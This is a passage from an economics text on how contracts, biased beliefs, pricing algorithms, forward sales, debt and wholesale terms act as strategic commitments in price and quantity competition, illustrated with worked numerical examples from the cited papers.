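price = 43 − (2/3) × own output − (1/3) × rival's output.

When the firms compete on output without intervention, each makes 19.8 units, charges 23.2 and earns about 261, compared with 242 when they compete on price. Customers are equally willing to switch in both cases. But a firm that raises its price by 1 loses 2 units if its rival keeps its price fixed, and only 1.5 if the rival keeps its output fixed, because the rival's price then has to rise by 0.5. A firm competing on output therefore has less reason to hold its price down.

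Now let one government introduce a subsidy or tax of 1.5 per unit. The table shows how its country's net gain changes.

| | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 1.5 | +1.1 | −3.3 |
| Tax of 1.5 | −2.8 | +1.1 |

If the firms compete on price, this subsidy loses about three times as much as it would earn if they competed on quantity. The government would therefore have to be about 75 per cent sure that they compete on quantity to expect any benefit. A smaller subsidy would require less certainty, but it would also earn less.

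It is hard to be confident about whether firms compete on price or quantity. Watching them post prices is not enough, since Kreps and Scheinkman showed that price competition between firms that have already built their capacity can produce the same outcome as quantity competition. Miller and Pazgal (2003), in *Strategic Trade and Delegated Competition*, quote Paul Krugman's 1993 verdict that the case for strategic trade policy, "while ingenious, is probably of minor real importance", because the right policy depends on details of market structure that governments are unlikely to get right. James Brander himself conceded in a 1995 survey that even the sign of the best policy might be difficult to determine. One way round the problem is to subsidise capacity instead. Miller and Pazgal cite a model by Maggi (1996) in which a small capacity subsidy always helps the home country, whether the outcome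 is nearer to price or to quantity competition.

### Contracts that remove the difference

Price and quantity competition lead to different outcomes because managers behave differently under each, and owners can change that behaviour. In the example, the price is 21 under price competition and 23.2 under quantity competition. Owners make price-setting managers softer and quantity-setting managers tougher, so delegation brings the two outcomes closer together.

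Miller and Pazgal (2001) show in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* that the two kinds of competition lead to the same outcome when each owner can reward her manager for the firm's own profit plus some multiple, positive or negative, of the rival's profit. Their formulas give the last row of this table.

| Contract | Price and profit if managers choose prices | Price and profit if managers choose quantities |
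|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 21 / 242 | 23.2 / 261.4 |
| Profit and sales | 22 / 252 | 22.16 / 253.4 |
| Own and rival's profit | 22.375 / 255.2 | 22.375 / 255.2 |

The owners reach the same outcome whether their managers choose prices or quantities, but they give different instructions in each case. If managers choose prices, each owner adds a third of the rival's profit to her manager's objective, which makes him hesitate to take the rival's customers. If managers choose quantities, she subtracts a fifth of the rival's profit, which gives him a reason to hurt the rival. Under either instruction, he makes 24.75 units minus a fifth of the rival's output. The rival's owner in effect chooses a point on the line this rule describes, and it makes no difference to her whether he follows the rule by choosing prices or quantities. Miller and Pazgal show that the result also holds when one manager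 chooses a price and the other a quantity, and for any finite number of firms.

Contracts based on sales do not quite achieve this, because they can shift the manager's line but not change its slope. Expressed in quantities, the slope stays at −2/7 if managers choose prices and −1/4 if they choose quantities. The remaining gap is small in this example, because the sales contracts shrink the difference in price from 2.2 to 0.16.

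Miller and Pazgal applied their result to trade and found that if the products are substitutes, both governments subsidise, whichever way the managers compete. This removed the uncertainty about whether to subsidise or tax. In their model, each government first sets a subsidy or tax, then the owners choose contracts based on both firms' profits, and then the managers compete. If the rival's contract were fixed, a government could not help its own firm, because the firm's owner has already picked the best point on the rival manager's reaction line. But a subsidy leads the rival's owner to choose a less aggressive contract, which moves that line. In the example, both governments pay a subsidy of 0.6 per unit, so the price falls to 22 and each country gains 252, less than the 255.2 it would have had under free trade.

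The argument is a good answer to the claim that everything depends on whether firms set prices or quantities, but it is less useful as advice to a trade ministry. Miller and Pazgal know of no firm that uses their exact contract, though they cite evidence that managers do care about relative performance. Rewarding a manager for a competitor's profit could also attract the attention of competition authorities. If the law ruled out positive weights on the rival's profit, owners of price-setting firms could do no better than to reward managers for their own firm's profit alone, and their price would return to 21, while quantity-setting firms could keep their negative weights and stay at 22.375.

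Letting owners choose both the slope and the position of their managers' response lines does not solve the problem either. The equivalence still holds, but Miller and Pazgal show that any combination of positive prices and quantities consistent with demand can then be an equilibrium. A government would no longer need to know how the firms compete, but it could not predict what they would do.

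## Biased beliefs and algorithms as commitments

The distortions so far have come from a contract, a subsidy or a tax. A manager who wants only profit can have the same effect on a rival if he is wrong about the facts. In the first quantity example, each owner chose a contract that made her manager act as if the unit cost were 28 instead of the true 40, so he followed the rule q₁ = 36 − q₂/2. An unbiased manager follows q₁ = 30 − q₂/2. A manager paid purely on profit would also follow the first rule if he underestimated the unit cost by 12, or if he always thought the rival was making 12 units fewer than it was. The rival responds to the extra output in the same way whether a bonus or a mistake caused it.

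A firm could therefore gain from a biased position even if no one planned it. Economists first turned to evolution to study whether such mistakes would last.

### Why some distortion nearly always pays

Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that markets favour firms that act as if they maximise profit, because these firms drive out the others. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) show that this argument fails in almost every game in which players react to each other. In their model, each player maximises his true payoff plus an extra term, called a disposition, which distorts his aims or his view of the facts. Its strength can be positive, negative or zero, so a positive value might stand for altruism and a negative one for spite. The players act on their distorted payoffs, but their success depends on the true ones.

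Suppose neither player is biased at first, and one of them acquires a slight disposition. His true payoff then changes at the rate

(effect of his own choice on his payoff) × (change in his choice) + (effect of the rival's choice on his payoff) × (change in the rival's choice).

As in the earlier examples, a slight change in his own choice costs him almost nothing, so only the effect of the rival's response matters. Heifetz and colleagues prove that this effect is almost never zero.

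The theorem shows that a disposition of some strength helps, but not whether it should be positive or negative. In the quantity example, a manager who slightly underestimates the unit cost raises the firm's profit, but one who overestimates it as 43 lowers the profit from 400 to 378. The theorem holds for "almost" every game in the sense that, if payoffs and dispositions were drawn at random from a rich enough family, the chance of an exception would be zero. Heifetz and colleagues point out that this extends the earlier findings on strategic delegation, since the disposition could belong to a hired manager. In almost every such game, an owner can gain by hiring a manager whose preferences differ from her own.

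The proof requires choices that can vary continuously and an equilibrium that is not at the edge of the possible range. If each firm in the quantity example had capacity for only 15 units, it would want to make 22.5, so a slightly more aggressive manager would change nothing. The result also assumes that players can observe each other's dispositions, although Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which it holds when these observations are somewhat noisy.

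The evolutionary model has two large populations, one for each role in the game, whose members meet at random. Types that earn more become more common within their own population. The populations cannot settle on unbiased play, because if everyone in one population were unbiased, a slightly biased type in the other would earn more than the unbiased members of its own population and spread.

This argument doesn't show where the populations end up, but one of their examples does. Each player's true payoff is (A − b × rival's choice − own choice) × own choice, and an overconfident player overestimates the return on each unit of his own choice by some amount. Provided that the initial range of biases is wide enough, selection leads both populations to an overestimate of

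b²A / (4 + 2b − b²).

With A = 60, the overestimate is about 3.2 if b is 0.5, and about 5.5 if b is −0.5, when the players' choices help each other. Overconfidence is therefore an advantage in both kinds of game, and disappears only when b is zero and the players do not affect each other. As b approaches 1, the game approaches the quantity example and the overestimate approaches 12, the same amount that owners took off their managers' perceived costs, so selection produces the same distortion that two calculating owners would choose.

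### Wishful thinking about the rival

In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) study mistakes about what the other player is doing. Each player has a rule that turns the rival's actual choice into the choice he believes the rival is making. He may misjudge the size of a change, but he cannot mistake an increase for a decrease. In a biased-belief equilibrium, both players choose best responses to what they believe, and neither could earn a higher true payoff with a different rule.

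In the quantity example, two firms with perfectly accurate and responsive beliefs are not in such an equilibrium. If firm 1's manager were wrongly convinced that firm 2 would make nothing, he would produce the monopoly output of 30 units. Firm 2 would correctly anticipate this and cut back, so firm 1 would earn the Stackelberg leader's profit. The Cournot outcome can still be an equilibrium if each manager is certain that the other will make 20 units and ignores any sign to the contrary, because neither firm can gain from a commitment that the other will not notice. These beliefs are correct only because neither firm departs from the equilibrium.

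Heller and Winter's price example has two shops at opposite ends of a street, with customers spread evenly along it. Walking the whole street costs a customer 1, and each customer buys one item from whichever shop is cheaper, including the cost of the walk. The items cost the shops nothing. If both shops have accurate beliefs, each charges 1 and earns 0.5 per customer on the street.

Suppose that whenever the rival charges a price p between 0.5 and 2, the shop believes the price is 2p − 1. Its best response is halfway between 1 and the price it believes, which works out to p, so it unintentionally matches its rival. If the rival charges more than 2, the shop believes the price is 3, the highest allowed, and charges 2. When both shops have this bias, a shop gains no customers by cutting its price, because the other follows, but the other won't follow it above 2. Both can therefore charge 2,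 each believing that it is undercutting the other by 1, and earn 1 each, twice as much as before.

Mistakes of this kind are wishful thinking, since each player believes the rival's choice is better for him than it is. Heller and Winter find that wishful thinking is the rule whether choices are strategic substitutes or strategic complements, except when a player is already at the limit of what he can choose. Pessimism can benefit a player when the two players react in opposite directions, as when one firm sets a price and the other a quantity. A price-setting firm that overestimates its rival's output will charge less, which makes the rival produce less.

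The theory is much less definite about the size of the mistakes. In the street example, suitable beliefs can support any common price from 1 to 2, because Heller and Winter allow the belief to be almost any rising function of the rival's choice. A player can therefore reward and punish his rival through his own misperceptions. A model that restricts the mistake to a single number makes a more precise prediction.

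### Firms that choose their analytics

In *Naive analytics*, Berman and Heller (2025) study firms that use algorithms, possibly biased, to estimate how strongly their customers respond to prices or advertising. Each firm treats its estimate as correct and makes the decision that looks best. In equilibrium, no firm could earn more by switching to an algorithm with a different bias. A firm need not know that its algorithm is biased, as long as it keeps whichever algorithm earns it more.

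In their duopoly example, this raises prices from about 16.7 to 25 and each firm's profit from about 277.8 to 375. The figures fit a market in which a firm sells

20 − own price + 0.8 × rival's price

units, and has no costs. If a firm raises its price by 1, it earns 1 more on every unit it still sells, but it loses the price of each unit it no longer sells. It therefore stops where

sales = (estimated units lost per 1 added to the price) × price.

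The true loss is 1 unit if the rival's price stays the same. If both algorithms estimate this correctly, both firms charge 16.7. If both algorithms estimate a loss of 0.6 units, both firms charge 25 and sell 15 units, which satisfies the rule because 0.6 × 25 = 15. The table lists firm 1's profit first.

| | Firm 2 estimates a loss of 1 | Firm 2 estimates a loss of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 estimates a loss of 1 | 277.8 / 277.8 | 351.6 / 287.1 |
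| Firm 1 estimates a loss of 0.6 | 287.1 / 351.6 | 375 / 375 |

The biased algorithm earns more whichever algorithm the other firm uses. An estimate of 0.6 is best against a rival with the same bias. When firm 1 raises its price by 1, it loses one unit of sales, but firm 2 eventually raises its own price by 0.5, which brings back 0.4 units and leaves a net loss of 0.6. The estimate therefore matches the loss after firm 2 has reacted, although it understates the loss if firm 2 keeps its price fixed.

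Firms gain more from this bias than from the contracts in the previous section. In the same market, owners who penalised their managers for each unit sold would settle on a penalty of about 7.3, and their prices would reach only 22.7. The penalty makes a manager charge more, but he still raises his price by only 0.4 when the rival raises its price by 1. A firm that underestimates price sensitivity both charges more and follows its rival's price more closely, which gives the rival a stronger reason to keep its own price high. A cartel would charge 50 and earn 500 per firm, so even this bias brings less than half of the possible gain.

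A firm may not discover the error by changing its price and counting the lost sales. If the rival changes its price by half as much during the test, the firm will measure a loss of 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 units, which matches the biased estimate.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that a similar error can arise without any selection for profit. In this model, each firm's algorithm tries out some prices, fits a demand model that leaves out competitors' prices, and then charges the price that the model estimates is best. The firms do not coordinate their trials, but their prices can start to move together once they act on their estimates. Sales then hold up well after a price increase partly because competitors have also become more expensive, but each firm's demand model attributes this to loyal customers, an error known as omitted-variable bias.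 In the paper's simulations, prices stay above the competitive level even when the firms have different products and unequal costs.

A firm could avoid the error by including the rival's price in its model. It could also randomly offer different prices to different customers on the same day. Both groups would then face the same rival price, so comparing them would give the true loss of 1 unit.

### Why overestimating advertising can hurt everyone

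Berman and Heller also find that the firms' algorithms overestimate how well advertising works, which leads the firms to overspend on it. They note that real firms overestimate its effect too. The effect on profit depends on how the rival responds. Both firms earn more than they would with accurate estimates if their choices are strategic complements, as in the price example, and less if their choices are strategic substitutes.

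Suppose two firms compete for the attention of the same customers, so that each advert brings in extra sales worth 100 minus the total number of adverts, and costs 40. This is the quantity example with adverts in place of units. A firm sees its total sales but not how many of them its adverts caused, so it can easily overestimate the adverts' effect. An algorithm that multiplies this effect by 1.43 leads to the same decisions as Fershtman and Judd's contract with a weight of 0.7 on profit, because counting 70 per cent of the cost is equivalent to counting 143 per cent of the revenue. In equilibrium, both firms have this bias, so each buys 24 adverts instead of 20 and earns 288 instead of 400.

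As with sales bonuses, a firm gains if it alone has the bias, but both firms lose if both have it. If the adverts instead helped the rival by introducing customers to a new kind of product, and encouraged it to advertise too, overestimating their effect would raise both firms' profits. The sign rule from the previous section also suggests that firms should underestimate advertising's effect when a rival's adverts harm them and the rival responds to more adverts with more of its own.

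### Misreporting to one's own software

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) consider people who deliberately give false information to software that acts for them. Each user enters a few details, such as production costs, and a learning agent then plays a game many times for the user. The agents minimise regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by always making the single choice that looks best in hindsight. The user's payoff is the average profit over all rounds, calculated from the true costs.

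Kolumbus and Nisan show that a firm can often gain by giving its agent false facts, even though the agent tries to do the best it can with the facts it has. In one example, two firms choose quantities, the price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2. The average play of regret-minimising agents in such a market approaches the Nash equilibrium for the costs reported to them.

| Reports | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
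|---|---|---|
| Both report the true cost of 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 reports 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

If its rival reports truthfully, firm 1 does best by reporting 3/8. In equilibrium both firms report 2/5, and each firm's profit falls from 1/36 to 1/50. This is the delegation game from the quantity example, scaled down.

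Software lets a private instruction influence the rival. In Fershtman and Judd's model, a manager has to know his rival's contract before he chooses his output. A learning agent does not need this information, because it observes what the other agent produces in each round and gradually adjusts. The false report only has to stay in place long enough for the rival's agent to adjust. That agent is also a passive learner. As Kolumbus and Nisan point out, such agents never try to punish or reward each other, so an aggressive report leads the rival's agent to cut output rather than start a price war.

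In such a market, with two firms, linear demand and constant unit costs, users report their costs truthfully in only two situations. In the first, at least one firm would produce nothing if both told the truth, so there is no competitor to influence. In the second, both firms have no production costs, and users report truthfully only because the software does not accept negative costs. If the price were 100 minus total output, each user would otherwise report a cost of −20.

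Kolumbus and Nisan prove that misreporting never reduces total output, so customers pay the same or less. They also state that if both firms still produce in the equilibrium with misreporting, neither earns more than it would if both were truthful. This holds for firms with similar costs, but not when costs differ widely. In the earlier example with true costs of 40 and 55, both firms still produce, and the low-cost firm earns more when both distort than when neither does.

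Results differ in other games. In some variants of matching pennies, where one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ, each user can gain if only she misreports, but in equilibrium both earn exactly what they would have earned by telling the truth. In a related paper on auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that learning agents reverse the standard bidding advice. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, a person bidding directly does best to bid what the item is worth to her, but a user of a learning agent can gain by misreporting that value. When the winner pays her own bid, a person bidding directly should normally bid less than the item is worth to her, but users do best to tell their agents the true value.

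The effect of a false belief or report also depends on what it is about. Heller and Winter show that wrong beliefs about the other player cannot change the outcome of a game in which one player has a dominant strategy, such as the prisoner's dilemma, because that player will use it whatever he believes about the rival. But a user who misreports his own payoffs to his agent can make it take a different action, and Kolumbus and Nisan show that a user with a dominant strategy may gain from this.

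### Would firms not learn from their mistakes?

A firm with a biased algorithm may eventually notice that it could earn more at a different price, but correcting the bias can lower its profit once its rival responds. In Berman and Heller's example, suppose that both firms charge 25 and firm 1 discovers that it loses 1 unit of sales, not 0.6, when it raises its price by 1 and its rival's price stays the same. It cuts its price to 20, and its profit rises from 375 to 400. But firm 2 now loses customers, and even with its biased algorithm it lowers its price to 22.5. Firm 1's profit drops to 360. After further adjustment, firm 1 charges 18.75 and earns 351.6, less than the 375 it earned before correcting the mistake.

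Whether the bias survives therefore depends on how long firms wait before they judge an algorithm. A firm that compares profits over a few days will prefer the accurate estimate, and if both firms do this, each will earn 277.8. A firm that waits until its rival has reacted will prefer the biased estimate. This is plausible where competitors adjust their prices daily, but less so where they take a year to react, since many other things will have changed by then and a 6 per cent difference in profit would be hard to trace to the algorithm.

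Whether a bias survives also depends on whom the firm compares itself with. After firm 1 corrects its estimate, it earns 351.6 while its biased rival earns 287.1, so accuracy looks more profitable to anyone comparing the two. If firms copied the most profitable competitor in their own market, they would soon abandon the bias. The evolutionary models avoid this because a player's success depends on how it does relative to others in the same role, who face other opponents. That reasonably describes many local markets with similar pairs of firms, but not a single national market with two large sellers. In quantity competition, a firm that alone adopts the best bias earns more than it did before and more than its rival, so both comparisons favour the bias.

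These arguments explain how an error might last without anyone intending it, whereas strategic distortion is deliberate. Kolumbus and Nisan's users know their true costs and choose to report something else, as does an owner who writes a biased contract. But a firm in Berman and Heller's model may hold a biased position without knowing it, and the firms in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize* hold one only because their demand models leave out competitors' prices.

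The prices may be identical in all these cases, but the firms would react differently to better information. Suppose a consultant proved to both firms in the price example that the true loss is 1 unit. A firm that had deliberately chosen 0.6 would already know this and would keep using it. Two firms that had trusted their software might both correct the figure, and their customers would then pay 16.7 instead of 25.

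## Forward sales, debt and supply contracts as commitments

If a firm has already sold part of its output at a fixed price, its manager will produce more than he otherwise would, even if he wants only profit and knows all the facts, so better information would not remove this bias. Allaz and Vila (1993) showed in *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* that this effect gives large firms a reason to sell early even when they face no risk.

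### Selling output in advance

A forward contract sets the price now for goods that the seller will deliver later. The seller could instead wait and sell on the spot market at the price on the day. In Allaz and Vila's model, two firms first sell some output forward. Each then sees how much the other has sold forward, and both choose their total output. Competing traders buy the contracts. They foresee the spot price and pay that price, so a firm makes neither a profit nor a loss on the contracts.

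Suppose firm 1 in the quantity example has sold f₁ units forward. A lower spot price no longer hurts it on those units, only on the remaining q₁ − f₁. Its manager therefore maximises

(100 − q₁ − q₂) × (q₁ − f₁) − 40 × q₁,

and his best response is q₁ = (60 + f₁ − q₂)/2. A manager with a perceived cost of 40 − f₁ would follow the same rule, so selling 12 units forward has the same effect as a bonus of 12 for each unit sold.

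Choosing how much to sell forward is then the same problem the owners faced in the delegation game. If only firm 1 trades forward, it sells 15 units forward, produces 30 and earns the Stackelberg leader's profit of 450. If both trade forward, firm 1's best position is f₁ = 15 − f₂/4, firm 2's is f₂ = 15 − f₁/4, and each sells 12 units forward. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as with sales bonuses, and the price is again 52, but neither firm has a biased manager.

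Allaz and Vila also let the firms trade forward several times before they produce. Liski and Montero (2004) give the resulting price in *Forward trading and collusion in oligopoly*. In the example, it is 40 + 60/(3 + 2N) after N rounds.

| Rounds of forward trading | Units each firm sells forward | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
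| 1 | 12 | 24 | 52 | 288 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 25.7 | 48.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 20 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 178 |
| 10 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 42.6 | 75 |

After each round, the unserved demand is a smaller version of the original market, so each firm again has a reason to sell part of it early. With two rounds, each firm sells about 8.6 units in each round. As the number of rounds grows, the price approaches the unit cost.

That limit is fragile. Breitmoser found that if demand is convex or marginal costs rise with output, the price stays above the competitive level however many rounds there are. In Mitraille and Thille's (2017) model with uncertain demand, firms may sell less in advance because a firm that has already sold a lot risks finding demand too weak for further profitable sales. Miller and Podwol (2017), in *Forward Contracts, Market Structure, and the Welfare Effects of Mergers*, point out that the model also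 needs some friction to keep the number of rounds finite, because a firm would always like one more chance to trade at its rivals' expense.

Firms that meet repeatedly can use forward sales to support a cartel. Suppose two firms sell identical goods at posted prices, face the demand and costs of the quantity example, and agree to charge 70 and sell 15 units each. A firm that slightly undercuts the other earns about 900 instead of 450 in that period, but nothing afterwards, because the price falls to cost permanently. The agreement holds if profit in the next period is worth at least half as much as profit today. But if both firms have already sold their 15 units forward, a firm that cheats can only win additional buyers. The best it can do is charge 55, sell 15 more units and earn an extra 225, so the agreement holds if next period's profit is worth at least a third of today's. Liski and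 Montero found that forward trading also helps collusion under quantity competition, although a regulator who forces firms to sell a large share of output forward may make collusion harder.

### Buying one's own output

Mahenc and Salanié (2002), in *Softening Competition through Forward Trading*, show that firms that compete on price gain from the opposite position, buying their own product forward. A firm that has done this gains when the spot price rises, so it charges more, and its rival then charges more as well.

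In the price example, each firm sells 43 − 2 × own price + rival's price at a unit cost of 10. Under Mahenc and Salanié's formula, each firm buys forward one-seventh as many units as it sells, so it sells 21 units, buys 3 forward and charges 22. If a firm raised its price by 1, it would gain 21 on its sales and 3 on its forward position, but lose 24 from two fewer sales at a margin of 12 each. These effects cancel, so the firm keeps its price at 22. Both firms earn 252, the same as when their owners set a perceived cost of 11.5.

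A firm that has bought forward also controls the price that traders on the other side must pay to settle, which puts them at risk. Mahenc and Salanié describe how futures exchanges limit this risk. The law may forbid "artificial" prices, and a trader may be able to pay a penalty instead of the spot price. Mahenc and Salanié show that if the penalty is high enough, nobody pays it in equilibrium and prices still rise.

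They connect their result to the coffee market of the late 1970s. In November 1978, traders from producing countries held 35 per cent of the contracts to buy coffee on the New York exchange. Shortly afterwards, a group of exporters faced charges of colluding on prices. This is evidence that producers buy forward, but weaker evidence that they do so for the reason in the model, because an organised cartel would gain from higher prices without needing to influence a rival.

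### Pay that depends on the rival

A manager's pay can also depend on how his firm does against its competitor. In *Strategic incentives for market share*, Ritz (2005) studied managers who receive a share of profit plus a bonus for market share. He found that when firms compete on quantity, their owners do better with this bonus than with a sales bonus.

The advantage comes from how the manager reacts to his rival. With a sales bonus, he cuts output by half a unit whenever the rival adds one, which encourages the rival's owner to be aggressive. With a market-share bonus, he cuts less, because each extra unit adds less to his share than the one before, making his output less responsive to changing conditions. The rival's owner then gains less from being aggressive and therefore chooses a milder incentive.

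Miller and Pazgal's contract, which subtracts part of the rival's profit from the manager's reward, has a stronger effect of the same kind. If the rival expands, the manager has less reason to cut back, because his output hurts the rival more when the rival has more units to sell. In the quantity example, each owner would subtract a third of the rival's profit. The table compares the contracts when both owners use the same one.

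| Manager's reward | Cut in output when the rival adds 1 unit | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
| Profit and sales | 0.5 | 24 | 52 | 288 |
| Profit and market share | 0.41 | 23.2 | 53.6 | 315 |
| Own profit less a third of the rival's | 0.33 | 22.5 | 55 | 337.5 |

Paying managers for market share leads to higher prices than paying them for sales, even though it rewards them for beating each other. Both owners do better when both use market-share pay, but each would choose it for its own profit alone, because an owner earns more with it than with a sales bonus whichever of the two contracts the other owner uses. If one owner uses market-share pay and the other uses a sales bonus, the first earns about 346 and the second about 270.

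Owners also have an ordinary reason to use relative pay, since comparing a manager with a competitor protects him from bad luck that hits the whole industry. Salas Fumas (1992) analysed how owners weigh this risk sharing against the effect on competition, as Kao, Menezes and Quiggin (2014) describe in *Delegation and the choice of strategic variable in oligopoly games*.

Ritz found market share among the criteria for executive pay in the 2004 shareholder statements of General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. None of the firms he examined based executive pay on relative profits. He treats a car maker's output as a capacity decision, which makes it reasonable to describe the industry as competing on quantity. If car makers' discounts are closer to price competition, a market-share bonus gives managers the wrong incentive, and each owner would do better to drop it whatever the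 others do.

### Debt and the owners' appetite for expansion

Brander and Lewis (1986) showed in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* that borrowing can commit a firm to higher output. This happens because the firm's owners have limited liability, so they do not have to repay its debts themselves. If the firm goes bankrupt, they get nothing, however badly it has done.

Suppose the demand line in the quantity example starts at either 90 or 110, with equal probability, and both firms must choose output before they know which. Without debt, only the average matters, so each firm makes 20 units and earns 400 on average. Now suppose firm 1 promises to repay lenders 400 after the sales.

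1. If demand is weak, firm 1 cannot earn 400 against such a rival, so the lenders take everything it has.
2. Its owners therefore care only about strong demand, and choose output as if the line always started at 110. This has the same effect as lowering the perceived cost by 10.
3. Firm 1 makes 26.7 units, and firm 2 cuts its output to 16.7.
4. Firm 1 earns 178 if demand is weak and 711 if it is strong, an average of 444.

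The lenders foresee this, so they pay 289 (ignoring interest) for a promise that will bring them either 178 or 400. The owners keep the 289 and expect another 156 after repayment, for a total of 444, which is 44 more than without debt. This gain comes from firm 2, since the lenders break even on average. If both firms take on debt of 400, each produces 23.3 units and is worth 311. A firm without debt would be worth only 278 if its rival borrowed, so both borrow.

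Brander and Lewis compare the indebted firm to a football team that is losing late in the game and takes risks because it has nothing more to lose. The comparison holds only if extra output is most valuable in good times. They allow for the opposite case, for instance where firms compete through advertising that works best when demand is weak. Debt would then make a firm hold back, so for strategic reasons it would choose not to borrow.

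The direction of debt's effect also varies under price competition. If demand is uncertain, owners who ignore the bad outcomes plan for strong demand and charge more. If costs are uncertain, they plan for low costs and charge less. Showalter (1999), in *Debt as an Entry Deterrent Under Bertrand Price Competition*, found both effects, and noted evidence that firms with more debt tend to produce less and charge more. *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts* finds that debt can reduce output even under quantity competition. When lenders know less than the firm and design the loan accordingly, the cost of finance affects output more than the owners' willingness to take risks does. Povel and Raith (2004) list several models on each side, so a rival who sees a firm borrow cannot be sure whether it will expand or cut back.

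Debt can also strengthen a firm's bargaining position against a single customer, much like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer. Suppose a sale creates a gain of 100, which the firm and its customer would split equally. If the firm has already borrowed against 40 of that gain and paid the money to its owners, only 60 is left to divide. The owners get 30 from the sale and 40 from the loan, for a total of 70 instead of 50. *Capital Structure and the Product Market*, a set of teaching notes, reviews models in which firms use debt this way against unions, regulators and buyers. However, if the gain turns out smaller than the debt, the sale does not happen.

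### Wholesale terms

A manufacturer can change a retailer's cost per unit through the wholesale price. In *Vertical Separation* (1988), Bonanno and Vickers showed that manufacturers can gain by selling through independent retailers instead of directly to consumers.

In the price example, suppose each manufacturer makes its product for 10 a unit and sells it to its own retailer for 11.5. Each retailer charges 22 and sells 21 units, earning 220.5, which the manufacturer collects through a fixed franchise fee agreed in advance. The manufacturer also makes 31.5 on its wholesale sales, so it earns 252 in total. The higher cost is real to the retailer, so it charges 22 without having a distorted goal or making a mistake.

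If retailers compete on quantity, a manufacturer would instead use the same contract to sell below cost. With a cost of 40, it would charge its retailer 28 and recover the loss through a larger fee. The fixed payment can also go from manufacturer to retailer, as in Shaffer (1991), cited in *Oligopoly Intermediation, Relative Rivalry, and the Mode of Competition* (Hamilton, Bontems and Lepore, 2013). If manufacturers compete for shelf space, a retailer can accept a wholesale price of 11.5 and ask for 31.5 in cash. The manufacturer then breaks even, and the retailer keeps the gain from softer competition.

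Rey and Stiglitz (1995) argued that exclusive territories can soften competition even without a franchise fee. If each retailer is the only seller of its brand in an area, it adds its own markup and raises its price when the competing brand becomes more expensive. A manufacturer that raises its wholesale price therefore loses fewer sales. But the markup also reduces sales, and in the price example this loss outweighs the gain from softer competition. Without a fee, each manufacturer would charge retailers 23.75 and earn about 176, compared with 242 if it sold directly to consumers.

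In *Hiring a manager or not*, Fanti and Scrimitore (2017) consider a firm that must buy an essential input from its competitor. The two firms compete on quantity, so their owners would normally reward managers for sales. But when the owners set the managers' contracts before the input price is set, both penalise sales. The buyer's owner wants her manager to seem less eager to buy, so that the supplier charges less. The supplier's owner also wants a lower input price than her manager would otherwise set, because the competitor will then buy more.

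### What rivals can see and what reversal costs

| Instrument | What a rival can see | What stands in the way of reversal | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling forward | The forward price, and sometimes the position | Traders ask more for the contracts | More aggressive |
| Buying forward | The forward price, and sometimes the position | Traders offer less for the contracts | Less aggressive |
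| Pay for market share or relative profit | Published criteria, but often not the weights | The manager's consent | More aggressive under quantity competition |
| Debt | The amount, if the firm publishes accounts | The lenders' consent | Depends on what is uncertain |
| Wholesale price | Often nothing | The retailer's consent | Less aggressive if above cost, more if below |

Mahenc and Salanié thought their model best suited to producers with large, visible positions, such as the marketing boards of major exporting countries. Smaller positions may not be visible. Hughes and Kao (1997) concluded that firms whose positions are hidden would stop selling forward and return to the Cournot outcome. Ferreira (2001), in *The Role of Observability in Futures Markets*, objected that firms can at least see the forward price. If traders cannot tell how much a firm is selling, that price does not fall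 when the firm sells more, so the firm keeps selling as long as the price exceeds its cost. In the quantity example, secrecy could therefore push the price below 52, possibly to 40, instead of returning it to 60.

Forward sales are harder to reverse profitably than a manager's sales bonus. Suppose only firm 1 has sold forward, 15 units at 55, and firm 2 has settled on producing 15 units. Firm 1 would now like to buy the contracts back and produce only 22.5 units, which would raise the price to 62.5. But traders who notice will ask for 62.5, leaving firm 1 with a profit of 394 instead of the 450 it would earn by keeping the contracts. If firm 1 had used a sales bonus instead, the owner and manager could quietly cancel the bonus, and the firm would earn 506.

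Owners and lenders face a similar temptation, because once firm 2 has cut its output to 16.7, they could raise firm 1's average profit from 444 to 469 by agreeing to cancel the debt and make fewer units. This is difficult if the firm has borrowed from many small bondholders, and *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) finds that such a deal may also fail when one side knows more than the other. A manufacturer and retailer can rewrite their terms more easily, but they gain less by doing so. If the rival charges 22, secretly returning to a wholesale price of 10 would add only about 1 to their joint profit of 252.

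## When a commitment is believed

An owner can earn more by secretly canceling her manager's sales bonus, and a rival who expects this has no reason to react to the bonus. The models so far have mostly assumed that rivals see a commitment clearly and that nobody can undo it. Economists have since relaxed these assumptions one at a time, and some results change completely.

### Contracts the rival cannot see

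Suppose manager 2 in the quantity example cannot see owner 1's contract, but assumes that it sets the equilibrium perceived cost of 28, and so makes 24 units. If owner 1 secretly tells her manager to maximise profit, he makes 18 units and she earns 324 instead of 288. Owner 2 can do the same. An owner does best if her manager acts on the true cost, whatever the rival makes, so neither manager should believe that the other's contract is biased unless he can see it. This leaves only the Cournot outcome, in which each firm makes 20 units.

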